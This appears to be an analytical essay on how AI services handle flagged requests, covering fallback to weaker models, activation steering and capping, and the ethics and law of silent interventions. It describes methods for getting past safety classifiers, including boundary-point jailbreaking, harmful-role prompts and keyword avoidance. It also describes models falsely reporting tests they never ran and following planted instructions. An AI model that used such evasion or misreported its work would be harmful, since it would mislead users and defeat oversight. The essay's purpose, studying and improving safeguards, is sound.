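A refusal, like a badly timed pause, can leave an agent's task half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records to a new database, and a toxicology report in record 4,001 sets off a classifier. The refusal leaves 4,000 records in the new system and 6,000 in the old one. The model can't record where it stopped, because the classifier has blocked its output.

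The surrounding software has to handle the effects of a refusal. If the refusal cuts off a command partway through, other programs can't read the fragment, so *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) advises developers to leave it out when they continue. Sending the same request again usually produces another refusal, because the flagged material is still in the conversation. Anthropic's API also reports a refusal as a successful response, so a monitoring program that only counts errors will miss it, and an overnight job could stop without anybody noticing until morning. Developers can limit the damage by having the software keep its own list of completed steps, which a person or another model can use to finish the job or reverse it.

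### How a flagged request reaches another model

Fallback keeps the task going with a different model. Suppose a company's program sends Claude Fable 5 a request about software exploits, and a classifier flags it before the model produces any output. The API returns an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". The API switches models only if the company has set up fallback in advance.

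Anthropic offers companies three ways to retry a request on another model. The API can handle the retry, using either the model Anthropic recommends for that category or up to three models the company has listed. Anthropic's programming library can manage the retry from the company's side, or the company can write its own code for it. When the API handles the retry, the company's program receives a single response that names the model that answered.

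If the program displays the answer as it arrives and the classifier fires midway, the second model continues from the text already written. If the program waits for the complete answer, the second model starts over without that text. For about an hour afterward, the API tries to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, since the first would probably refuse again. If the second model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal.

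In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Biology requests go from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back.

Anthropic has since extended fallback to less powerful models, with different rules for each. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes risky biology requests to Opus 5, while Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. On both Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright.

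At launch in June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in biology, the development of frontier AI models and the extraction of hidden reasoning, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. Cybersecurity blocks before any output remain free. A block on a legitimate virologist's request doesn't count as a false positive, so the virologist can end up paying for both Fable 5's refusal and the Opus answer.

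Switching models also wastes the stored processing of the conversation so far, because the second model has to redo it. Anthropic refunds this cost on most of its models if the retry goes to a replacement listed in its *Fallback credit*. Under the June rules, the refund cut the price of reprocessing from at least 1.25 times the normal input rate to a tenth of the normal rate. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the customer would pay for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000.

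### What a weaker model prevents

Falling back to a weaker model limits misuse because that model adds less to what an attacker could do alone. Anthropic gives this as its reason for sending biology requests to Opus 5. Most harmless users lose little, because they don't need the strongest model's full knowledge of the subject. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description, at launch, of an answer from Opus as "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

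Switching to a fallback model reduces the danger only to the extent that the fallback is worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. In that case, switching to Opus 4.8 would hinder an attacker only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request.

Fallback reduces harm from a model's own misconduct only if the replacement would misbehave less often in the same situations, and the replacement's lack of capability does not help with this. If the replacement would misbehave in a share r of the cases where the first model would have, fallback prevents at most 1 − r of the harm. Suppose the replacement makes false claims about its tests in 5 percent of all coding tasks, but in 60 percent of the tasks where Fable 5 would have done so. Fallback then prevents 40 percent of the false claims,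 not 95 percent. Two models from one company could easily overlap this much, because they may have learned the same bad habit from similar training.

The replacement model can also continue the first model's misconduct if it picks up the same conversation. For example, if the first model falsely wrote that all tests passed, the second may build on that claim without checking it. A developer who uses fallback against misconduct should remove the suspect passage and have the replacement start from the files and test results. The categories in Anthropic's guide cover risky subjects and attempts to copy Anthropic's models, but not a model deceiving its user.

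### Changing models in the middle of a long task

Switching models can harm a long task even when the replacement is honest and competent. For example, Fable 5 may have worked out in its hidden reasoning that a configuration file must stay unchanged because another office depends on it. Opus models can't read Fable 5's reasoning, so the API drops it. After a switch in mid-answer, the second model receives only the text of the unfinished answer, without the reasoning or commands. If Fable 5 didn't include the warning about the file in that text, the second model may edit the file.

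In a team of agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches models. The others stay on Fable 5, so part of a project may continue under a model that lacks the reasoning behind the plan. Developers can reduce this problem by having agents record their decisions and reasons in a shared file as they work.

There is some evidence on how switching models affects overall performance. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself on the long tasks of Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8 percent of the whole exam. These figures don't suggest that switching is much worse than using Opus from the start. But the diverted tasks were different from the rest and may have been easier or harder, so the comparison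 can't isolate the effect of the switch.

### Steering by choosing between sentences

Steering keeps the same model and changes what it writes. In Future Probe Controlled Generation, a method developed by Kortukov and colleagues, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence. A probe reads the activations at the end of each candidate and estimates how likely the finished response is to show the unwanted behavior. The system adds the candidate with the lowest estimate to the response, then repeats the process. The method doesn't alter the model's activations.

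The table shows how often three unwanted behaviors occurred without steering and with it, in percent:

| Model | Complied with a harmful request | Followed a planted instruction | Sided with a person in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70 → 29 | 62 → 28 | 70 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 → 36 | 79 → 73 | 70 → 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 → 3 | 85 → 58 | 59 → 43 |
| QwQ-32B | 52 → 32 | 86 → 78 | 66 → 40 |

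Every rate fell, but many remained high. A model that still complies with 29 percent of harmful requests needs another safeguard. The method can choose only among the candidate sentences the model generates, so it achieves little if they all lead toward the same bad outcome. It should work best on prompts where the candidates could lead to different outcomes.

Activation steering, the usual alternative to sentence selection, adds a fixed direction to the activations at every token. Kortukov and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the average activations of answers without the behavior from those of answers with it. When they limited steering to strengths that spoiled fewer than 10 percent of DeepSeek's responses, the two methods were about equally effective overall. Sentence selection did better on three of the six behaviors and slightly worse on two, including compliance with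 harmful requests.

The two methods differed more in the quality of the text. On DeepSeek, activation steering raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, in 9 of 12 tests, while sentence selection raised it in 1 of 12. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering had a stronger effect than sentence selection for three behaviors but ruined almost every response for the other three. It also usually had a stronger effect on QwQ-32B. Sentence selection did some damage too. When the researchers used it to steer DeepSeek away from siding with people in the wrong, 8 percent of the responses had the wrong format.

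Sentence selection takes more computing. With five candidates per sentence, the model writes about five times as much text as the user receives, and the user has to wait for each choice. More candidates made the steering stronger. A developer could avoid most of the extra computing and waiting by starting the selection only after a lightweight probe has flagged the request.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

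Activation steering can also be conditional, changing the model only when something looks wrong. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for models that slip out of their usual character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the activations of the model's default character to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis measures how close it is to its usual assistant character.

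In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness. A model's position after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave a harmful answer on the next. The roles of angel and demon lay about equally far from the assistant but led to different rates of harm, so distance alone doesn't make a model harmful.

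Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ along the axis. If h is the list of activations at a layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, then capping replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers applied the formula at every token in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

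Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that assigned the models a harmful role to try to get past their safeguards. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so even a full 60 percent cut would leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the value of τ, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

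Lu and colleagues' case studies show a kind of harm that refusal handles badly. In one simulated conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. A person in that position needs a better answer, and a refusal could leave them more alone. But each case study is a single conversation with a simulated user, and Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering.

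Capping may also affect normal conversations. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so many ordinary answers probably fall below it and get a small push. The problem is worse outside English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports Qwen3-32B's default position in 31 languages. Only English lay above the minimum Lu and colleagues had set using English text. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's default state, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues measured how far the activations would move, but not how much worse the answers would become. Still, a developer should set τ separately for each language before using capping on the public.

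### Whether steering hides the fault

Steering can make a faulty model look sound. If a coding model tends to skip its tests and steering suppresses every sign of this, the user sees honest work and the developer gets fewer complaints, but the model is unchanged. The fault may return when the steering is too weak or isn't running. The model's output also becomes poorer evidence, because a reviewer can't tell from it what the model would have done without steering.

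Steering can also degrade answers in ways the developer didn't intend. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behavior affected others, using 67 behaviors and three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often ran in only one direction, so that steering behavior A changed B but not the reverse. They were also largely predictable from the unsteered model, so a developer can look for them before release. One likely cause of damage, according to Haider's *GAPS* (2026), is that ordinary steering shifts every number in the activations, including those that are already where they should be, which moves the model away from its usual states. Haider's method changes only the numbers that currently look more typical of the unwanted behavior.

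Steering lets harmless users still get an answer from the model they chose. If it barely affects the quality of their answers, it is worth using at a much lower probability of misbehavior than a refusal. This argument is strong when the steering has passed tests on ordinary requests in the user's language, and weak otherwise. The developer can also keep track of the underlying fault. The service can log every case in which steering was active, and the developer can later run the unsteered model on a sample of those cases. If the unsteered model keeps misbehaving, it needs retraining.

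Steering alone is a poor choice where a single failure could be catastrophic. A 60 percent reduction is valuable for unhealthy conversations but far too small for requests about biological weapons.

### Asking the user or the model to look again

A clarifying question is a milder response to suspected misuse. The service might ask a security tester which systems the client has approved, and then limit its help to those. This works well when an honest reply would change the right answer, but an attacker can lie. Suppose a question takes half a minute of a harmless user's time. With the invented figures used earlier, either logging or fallback would be better at every probability of misuse unless the question averted more than about 16 percent of the harm. A request for something checkable, such as a signed scope of work, is more likely to exceed that figure than a question about intentions.

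Anthropic already offers something close to this. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the service pauses when a classifier flags a request. It doesn't ask what the user is trying to do, but the user can edit the message and retry, or send it to a weaker model. Editing lets an honest user clarify an ambiguous request, but it also gives an attacker another attempt.

When a warning concerns misconduct, the system can return it to the model and have the model review its work. The instruction should ask for evidence, such as the command and output for each test, because a vague warning about dishonesty might only lead the model to phrase the same false claim more carefully. There is some reason to expect this review to help. Han and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly independent of the direction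 separating refusal from compliance. A model may therefore detect a problem without acting on it, and a direct question could lead it to act. But a model that means to deceive can lie again, so software should check the evidence against the record of commands.

Han and colleagues, Kortukov and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues did not test a question or a second pass, so their results don't show how either would compare with refusal or steering. A developer could find out with fairly little effort by replaying flagged cases with each response and measuring how much harm remains and how many tasks harmless users complete.

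### Matching the response to the case

The right response depends on who is likely to cause the harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how confident the developer is that the flag is correct. In the table, "lower confidence" means a probability just high enough to justify doing more than logging the flag.

| Case | Can anyone undo the harm? | Lower confidence | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
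| Misuse with limited harm, such as a fake product review | Usually | Ask about the purpose | Refuse and explain |
| Misuse with severe harm, such as work on a pathogen | No | Fall back to a model without the dangerous capability | Refuse and review the account |
| False claim by the model, such as tests it never ran | Usually, if someone finds it in time | Have the model review its work and show evidence | Rerun the tests independently and warn the user |
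| Destructive action by an agent, such as deleting backups | Often not | Hold the command for a check | Block the command and hand the task to a person |
| Harmful drift in an emotional conversation | Sometimes not | Steer with a tested method | Steer and direct the user to human help |

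## Whether to tell the user

Users can see when a model refuses, but they may never notice that another model wrote an answer or that steering altered it, so the developer has to decide whether to tell them. An intervention is silent if the developer responds to a risk signal without telling the affected user at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried silent interventions in their products, and users objected each time. The companies haven't said whether activations triggered any of the three interventions below, but developers have to decide whether to tell users whatever the trigger.

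### ChatGPT, September 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, so a user in trouble might wait longer but get a more careful answer.

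When OpenAI began testing the router, it covered more than that example. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it applied to "sensitive or emotional topics", according to the AI news site The Decoder. The router switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT disclosed the switch only if the user asked. A user called Lex tested the router and found that it often sent harmless personal messages to the stricter model, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Asking which model was answering might therefore have triggered the switch.

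Critics found the router patronizing and wanted to know when and why it switched models. Some had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, because they had grown attached to its manner, and the switch took that away.

### Codex, February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out. On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) told users that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and might affect legitimate security work. It invited people doing high-risk security work to verify their identity but did not mention that a flagged request could go to a different model.

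A week later, a paying subscriber noticed during a working day that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found a response from GPT-5.2 in an entry dated February 12, which appears in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Some of the flags were mistakes, reportedly due to a bug that OpenAI soon fixed, but the same subscriber later saw the switch happen again despite having verified their identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user quoted what appears to be a company statement that it still planned to add notices for people whose requests it was rerouting.

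The notices were in place by April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a message in the product and a field in the response logs that names the model. Users kept reporting false positives, including one during routine user-interface work and another during a machine-learning competition. OpenAI has since promised not to switch models silently through its retry button.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

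Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, listed three areas in which classifiers would hand requests to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened. The 319-page system card described a fourth area, the development of frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Here Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic planned to limit it by changing the prompt, by steering, or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of weights. According to the card, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

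Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. A few customers could therefore be affected much more than average. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to about 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken about 3 percent.

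*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours and included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologized, and by June 11 it had promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic stop restricting this work altogether. That objection is separate from the complaint about secrecy, because a developer can restrict a subject openly.

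### The case for silence

An attacker who can see when a prompt is flagged can tell whether an attempt worked. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that mostly criticizes Anthropic's policy, explains this with a method from the UK AI Security Institute called boundary-point jailbreaking. The method develops prompts over many rounds, using only whether the classifier flagged each one. It found prompts that got a wide range of requests past Anthropic's classifiers.

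Without a visible flag, an attacker has to infer whether the safeguard is active from the quality of the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 80 percent of the time at full strength and 60 percent of the time when the safeguard weakens it. The attacker would have to run each wording of a request about 80 times to have a good chance of detecting whether it avoids the safeguard. With a visible flag, one or two attempts would be enough. An attacker who needs hundreds of rewordings would therefore have to make far more attempts without the flag.

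Hiding a safeguard can also help harmless users. If attackers can work out which requests a visible classifier blocks, the developer has to broaden it until it also blocks many harmless requests. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", and that this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning, although he considered the decision a serious mistake. He wrote that the hidden safeguard was the gentlest option that met Anthropic's requirements, if judged only by the answers users received.

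Open enforcement is also weakest against the people Anthropic was most worried about. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom bans accomplish little. A company that already ignores the terms of service can open a new account after a ban.

Other fields accept secrecy for similar reasons. In many countries, a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering is forbidden to tell the customer. Notifying the user can also do harm, since someone who has just confided suicidal thoughts might stop talking after seeing a message about an automated flag.

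### How far these arguments reach

The banking example supports silent logging better than silent weakening. A bank that files a secret report normally continues to process the customer's payments correctly. A developer can likewise record a score and investigate an account without misleading anyone about an answer. The example of the distressed user supports a gentle or slightly later notice, but not making an answer worse.

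The argument about attackers is stronger, but it depends on how easily they can grade the answers. Software can test code automatically, so a well-funded lab may easily afford 160 attempts. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognize the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen the model's full-strength answers doesn't know what they look like. Hiding the safeguard would therefore slow a capable attacker, perhaps for long enough to matter, but probably not stop one.

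The essay also argues that if silence protects better, it is odd that Anthropic used visible safeguards for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a failure could do more damage. Anthropic's statement that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, and take time to make robust, would explain the difference. In that case, Anthropic used silence to make up for an unfinished classifier, and could instead have released the model later or blocked more requests at first.

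### Errors that nobody can report

Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. When Codex users complained about mistaken flags in April, an OpenAI representative told one of them that the report would help tune the classifier. Fable 5 users couldn't have made such a report under the original policy. A developer that doesn't tell users can still measure errors by having its staff label a sample of flagged requests. But the staff often can't tell what the user was trying to do, and nobody outside the company can check their figures.

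Users may not notice even a complete change of model. A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was using Fable 5 to examine possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the visible safeguard moved the conversation to Opus 4.8. The reader wrote that Opus's work was good enough that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The switch did this user little harm, but the anecdote suggests that even attentive people can't be relied on to catch a subtler change.

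Hidden changes can also distort research results. Suppose a team tests Fable 5 on writing code to train models and compares it with a rival that solves 75 percent of the problems. Fable 5 solves 80 percent at full strength, but the safeguard affects half of the problems and cuts its success on those to 60 percent. The team therefore measures 70 percent and ranks Fable 5 below the rival. Repeating the test won't reveal the error, because the safeguard affects the same problems every time. If the team had a record of which model answered, as in the Codex logs, it could exclude the affected runs. Vaughan gives companies similar advice about audits, since a session may have run on a different model from the one they configured.

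A wrong result matters more if other people build on it. A safety researcher may wrongly conclude that a method for detecting deception doesn't work, because the safeguard weakened the model that wrote the test code. Much safety research involves training models, so it resembles the work that Anthropic wanted to restrict.

### How distrust spreads

Ready's objection, that users can't tell why an answer is bad, is more reasonable for users whose requests are affected more often. If the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of requests, then with the success rates above it is active in only about 0.06 percent of all failures. That share rises to about 46 percent for an organization in which it affects 30 percent of requests. But users don't know which group they belong to. The essay's author had talked with many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger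 the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5.

Mowshowitz argued that a visible safeguard would disturb people less than a hidden one, even if it acted ten times as often. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million requests a day. A hidden safeguard that affects 0.03 percent of them weakens 3,000 answers, and a visible one that acts ten times as often switches 30,000. If each weakened or switched answer takes up three minutes of the user's time, the visible safeguard takes up 81,000 more minutes a day. But Mowshowitz imagined that people might worry about a hidden safeguard on 3 percent of requests, which here would be 300,000 a day. If they spent more than about 16 seconds checking each of those answers, the hidden safeguard would take up more of their time overall.

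Nobody has published figures for how much Fable 5's users checked, or how many left. The evidence of lost trust consists mainly of statements by prominent researchers, who may not be typical users. Their statements are still relevant because they are the customers closest to the restricted work. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust the model in his own field, building models. He praised the reversal but said it did not fully repair the damage.

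The ChatGPT case shows how a disclosed purpose can widen. OpenAI's announcement gave acute distress as its example, but a few weeks later the router covered emotional topics in general. Users noticed because they could ask which model had answered. Under the first Fable 5 policy, Anthropic could have widened "frontier LLM development" to cover any training of models, and users would have seen only somewhat worse answers, which they might have blamed on an ordinary decline in the model. An outside auditor with access to the flagged requests could detect such a change without revealing individual flags to attackers, but Anthropic did not announce such an audit with the policy.

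### Whether openness caught more harmless work

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that robustness would "unfortunately mean more false positives" until it had improved the classifiers. This is plausible because a classifier that attackers can probe needs a wider margin. The reader whose check of a mathematical argument went to Opus 4.8 may have run into one of these false positives.

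But Anthropic has not published how often the safeguard acted on harmless requests before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was or how much of it came from making the safeguard visible. Later events suggest the increase did not last. By September, Anthropic had begun charging for blocked requests in this category because it found few false positives there. Some researchers would dispute what Anthropic counts as a false positive, but if its measurement is even roughly right, the visible classifier became fairly precise within about three months.

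Visible flags also led to some of the evasion that Anthropic feared. Mowshowitz quotes one researcher who claimed that Fable 5 would help with interpretability work as long as the prompts kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumed that such claims were mostly jokes or guesses. Vaughan advises Codex users to describe the defensive purpose of their work at the start of a prompt. If that keeps honest programmers from being flagged, it may also work for attackers. Developers who notify users should expect such advice to spread and give little weight to a stated purpose that nobody can check.

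### Policy, event, reason and score

A developer can tell users that a safeguard exists, that it has acted on a particular request, why it acted, and what score the request received. These disclosures differ greatly in how much they help users and attackers. The table shows what users could learn in the three cases before the companies made any changes.

| What users could learn | ChatGPT | Codex | Fable 5 |
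|---|---|---|---|
| That the policy existed | Yes, from a blog post | That monitors existed, but the announcement left out the switch | Yes, from the system card |
| That it had affected their request | By asking | From detailed logs | No |
| The specific reason or score | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Disclosing the policy poses little risk to the developer, because it doesn't tell an attacker which prompts get through. It also lets people decide whether to use the service for a given kind of work. Where the developer discloses the policy matters as well as how it is worded. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described three restrictions and promised to report each fallback, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that there were no other restrictions.

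Notifying users of a specific intervention helps them most, because they then know which answer to doubt. But it also makes it easier for attackers to probe the system. Adding a general reason, such as "cybersecurity", reveals little more to an attacker and lets the user know which permission to apply for.

A yes or no shows an attacker only which side of the threshold a prompt is on, while a score also shows how far away the threshold is. If replacing one word lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.94, the attacker knows to keep making similar changes, even though both prompts were blocked. An honest user would gain very little from the score and might read 0.88 as an 88 percent chance of harm, when the real chance could be far below 1 percent. Users generally don't need the score, although auditors and the people who decide appeals do.

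### Refusing openly and pretending to try

A user who gets a weakened answer that looks like a full effort has no reason to look for help elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal. The weakened answer can also waste more of the user's time than a refusal. For example, someone may spend an afternoon trying to repair a training program that the model could have fixed in a minute.

Anthropic and OpenAI both condemn secretly giving a worse answer in the principles they publish for their models. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be open about declining. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it should not hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic treats as a form of dishonesty. Anthropic also asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when the company running the service has restricted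 it, so that they can seek help elsewhere. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise treats a deliberately worse answer presented as a real attempt as a form of deception.

These documents govern what the model does, and a developer could argue that they don't apply to a safeguard outside it. Under the first Fable 5 policy, Anthropic would have weakened the answer by changing the model's prompt or activations, and the model might still have done its best. But whether the model or Anthropic was responsible, the user would have received a worse answer that looked like a full effort. It would be strange for a company to forbid its model to mislead people like this and then arrange the same result itself. Anthropic did publish the policy, which makes it less deceptive than a secret one, but a general statement on one page of a long document doesn't correct the impression a particular answer gives.

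Weakening a model as it works can also have unintended effects. In early prototypes of the safeguard, Anthropic saw repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning, along with signs of what the company called apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards, the model preferred the later, visible version, although it still had some concerns. This preference is weak evidence about what is right, especially since Anthropic trained the model to value openness.

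The objection is much weaker when a change makes the answer better for the user. If a system switches a suicidal message from the model the user selected to a reasoning model that handles it with more care, the answer is still a sincere attempt to help. The user may have picked the original model for a reason and so has an interest in knowing about the switch, but a label beside the answer would meet that interest.

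### What the law requires

No law was written with activation probes in mind, and courts have not settled how the main European rules apply to a chatbot that switches models or weakens an answer.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone using their personal data, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Other articles require the company to disclose that it makes such decisions and to provide meaningful information about the logic behind them.

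One weaker answer will rarely be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Losing an account that someone's work depends on is more likely to qualify. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, finding that the human involvement Uber cited was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a developer might not avoid Article 22 by having a reviewer approve whatever a probe flags. Even where the article applies, it doesn't clearly require developers to notify users at the time of each intervention.

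Article 17 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to such a duty. It applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. These services must give a user reasons when they hide or remove the user's content, suspend all or part of the service, or close the user's account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must state the facts, any use of automated tools, the rule in question and the ways to challenge the decision.

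Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is disputed. It stores conversations and uploaded files at the user's request, which resembles hosting, but the company's own model writes the answers, and declining to write something differs from hiding what a user has posted. The duty fits best when a company suspends an account or removes a chat the user has shared publicly. For the first Fable 5 policy, a lawyer could argue that Anthropic had partly suspended the service over a breach of its terms. Anthropic could reply that the service continued and that the company had only limited what its own product would write.

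The Amsterdam District Court has applied these laws to a hidden restriction on a social network. X, formerly Twitter, had made a user's account harder to find without telling him. In July 2024, the court held that X owed him a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act. In a parallel case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR because it significantly affected him in his work. X plainly hosts its users' posts, so the judgments don't resolve the question for chatbots. But they suggest that a court may take a restriction seriously even if the user can still log in and write.

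Consumer law covers whether customers get what they paid for. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a company that changes a digital service during a contract needs a valid reason stated in the contract and must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must generally give advance notice, and the consumer may cancel. It is unclear whether sending one request to GPT-5.2 counts as a change to the service or as part of how it normally works, and the answer depends partly on what the company promised. A subscription to "our best available models" gives the company more freedom to switch models than one that names GPT-5.3-Codex.

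A company can also break consumer law by leaving out something important. In 2020, French authorities fined Apple 25 million euros for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow down their phones. The slowdown had a respectable purpose, which was to stop phones with old batteries from shutting down, but Apple still had to disclose it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission accused AT&T of selling "unlimited" data plans without adequately disclosing that it slowed the connections of heavy users. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay 60 million dollars. By this standard, a sentence deep in a system card might not be enough if the advertising gives a different impression.

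Many people use Codex and Fable 5 for a business, and the EU's consumer rules mostly don't protect them. They have to rely on their contracts, which often give the developer broad freedom to limit the service. This matters because a hidden change can do the most damage in a company that runs thousands of requests a day without anyone reading the answers.

### Notices that people and programs can use

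A message to a person can be short. When a fallback model answers, the message might read: "An automated check linked this request to cybersecurity, so a different model answered. The check may be wrong. You can report a mistake here." This explains what happened and gives the general reason without accusing the user. OpenAI's older wording, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", doesn't specify which conversations were flagged or what the user should do.

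Programs need the same information in a form they can process. OpenAI returns the error code "cyber_policy" when it blocks a request or limits an account for cybersecurity reasons. Anthropic's refusal categories serve the same purpose, and when a fallback occurs, some of its interfaces also emit an event that other software can detect. A company could use these records to pause a job or exclude the affected runs from an experiment. Its customers don't receive the records, so students using a tutoring service built on Claude will learn of a fallback only if the service tells them. Developers should therefore require such notice in their contracts whenever a fallback could affect the result.

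A delayed notice can reduce what attackers learn. The service might tell users once a week that it had sent 14 of their 3,200 requests for further review, without listing which ones. An attacker who could use immediate notices to test a new wording every few seconds would instead get one total a week. This works for logging, which doesn't affect the answers. It works poorly when the service weakens answers, because the user may rely on one to publish a result or release a program before the notice arrives.

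When the signal concerns the model's own misconduct, there is much less reason to hide it from the user, because the user isn't the adversary. The service could show a message that it found no record of the tests the model reported and is running them now. But if the warning appears in text the model reads, a model inclined to deceive could learn what exposed it. The software should therefore show the warning outside the conversation, and the developer should be careful about using such warnings as training data.

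Some interventions will be wrong, and a notice is useful only if the user can do something about it. If a harmless request is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks the user to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short task description. In its developer guide, OpenAI mentions a seven-day limit on access and invites customers to contact support if they need a mistaken limit lifted sooner. Seven days is a long time for a security team responding to an attack, so the deadline for deciding an appeal should depend on how urgent the interrupted work is.

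An appeal should also be reviewed by someone or something other than the classifier that made the mistake. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who said they had been doing ordinary web design complained that an AI agent had handled the review and had "just said 'No'". The thread gives only the user's side. If the reviewer is a model with the same rules as the classifier, it will probably repeat the error. A person should be able to see the request, the score and the user's explanation.

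Having people review appeals is practical if the earlier checks are good. With the cascade in the worked example, about four full-time reviewers could handle the appeals even if every user with a confirmed flag appealed and each review took ten minutes.

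## Whether it is fair to act on a predicted disposition

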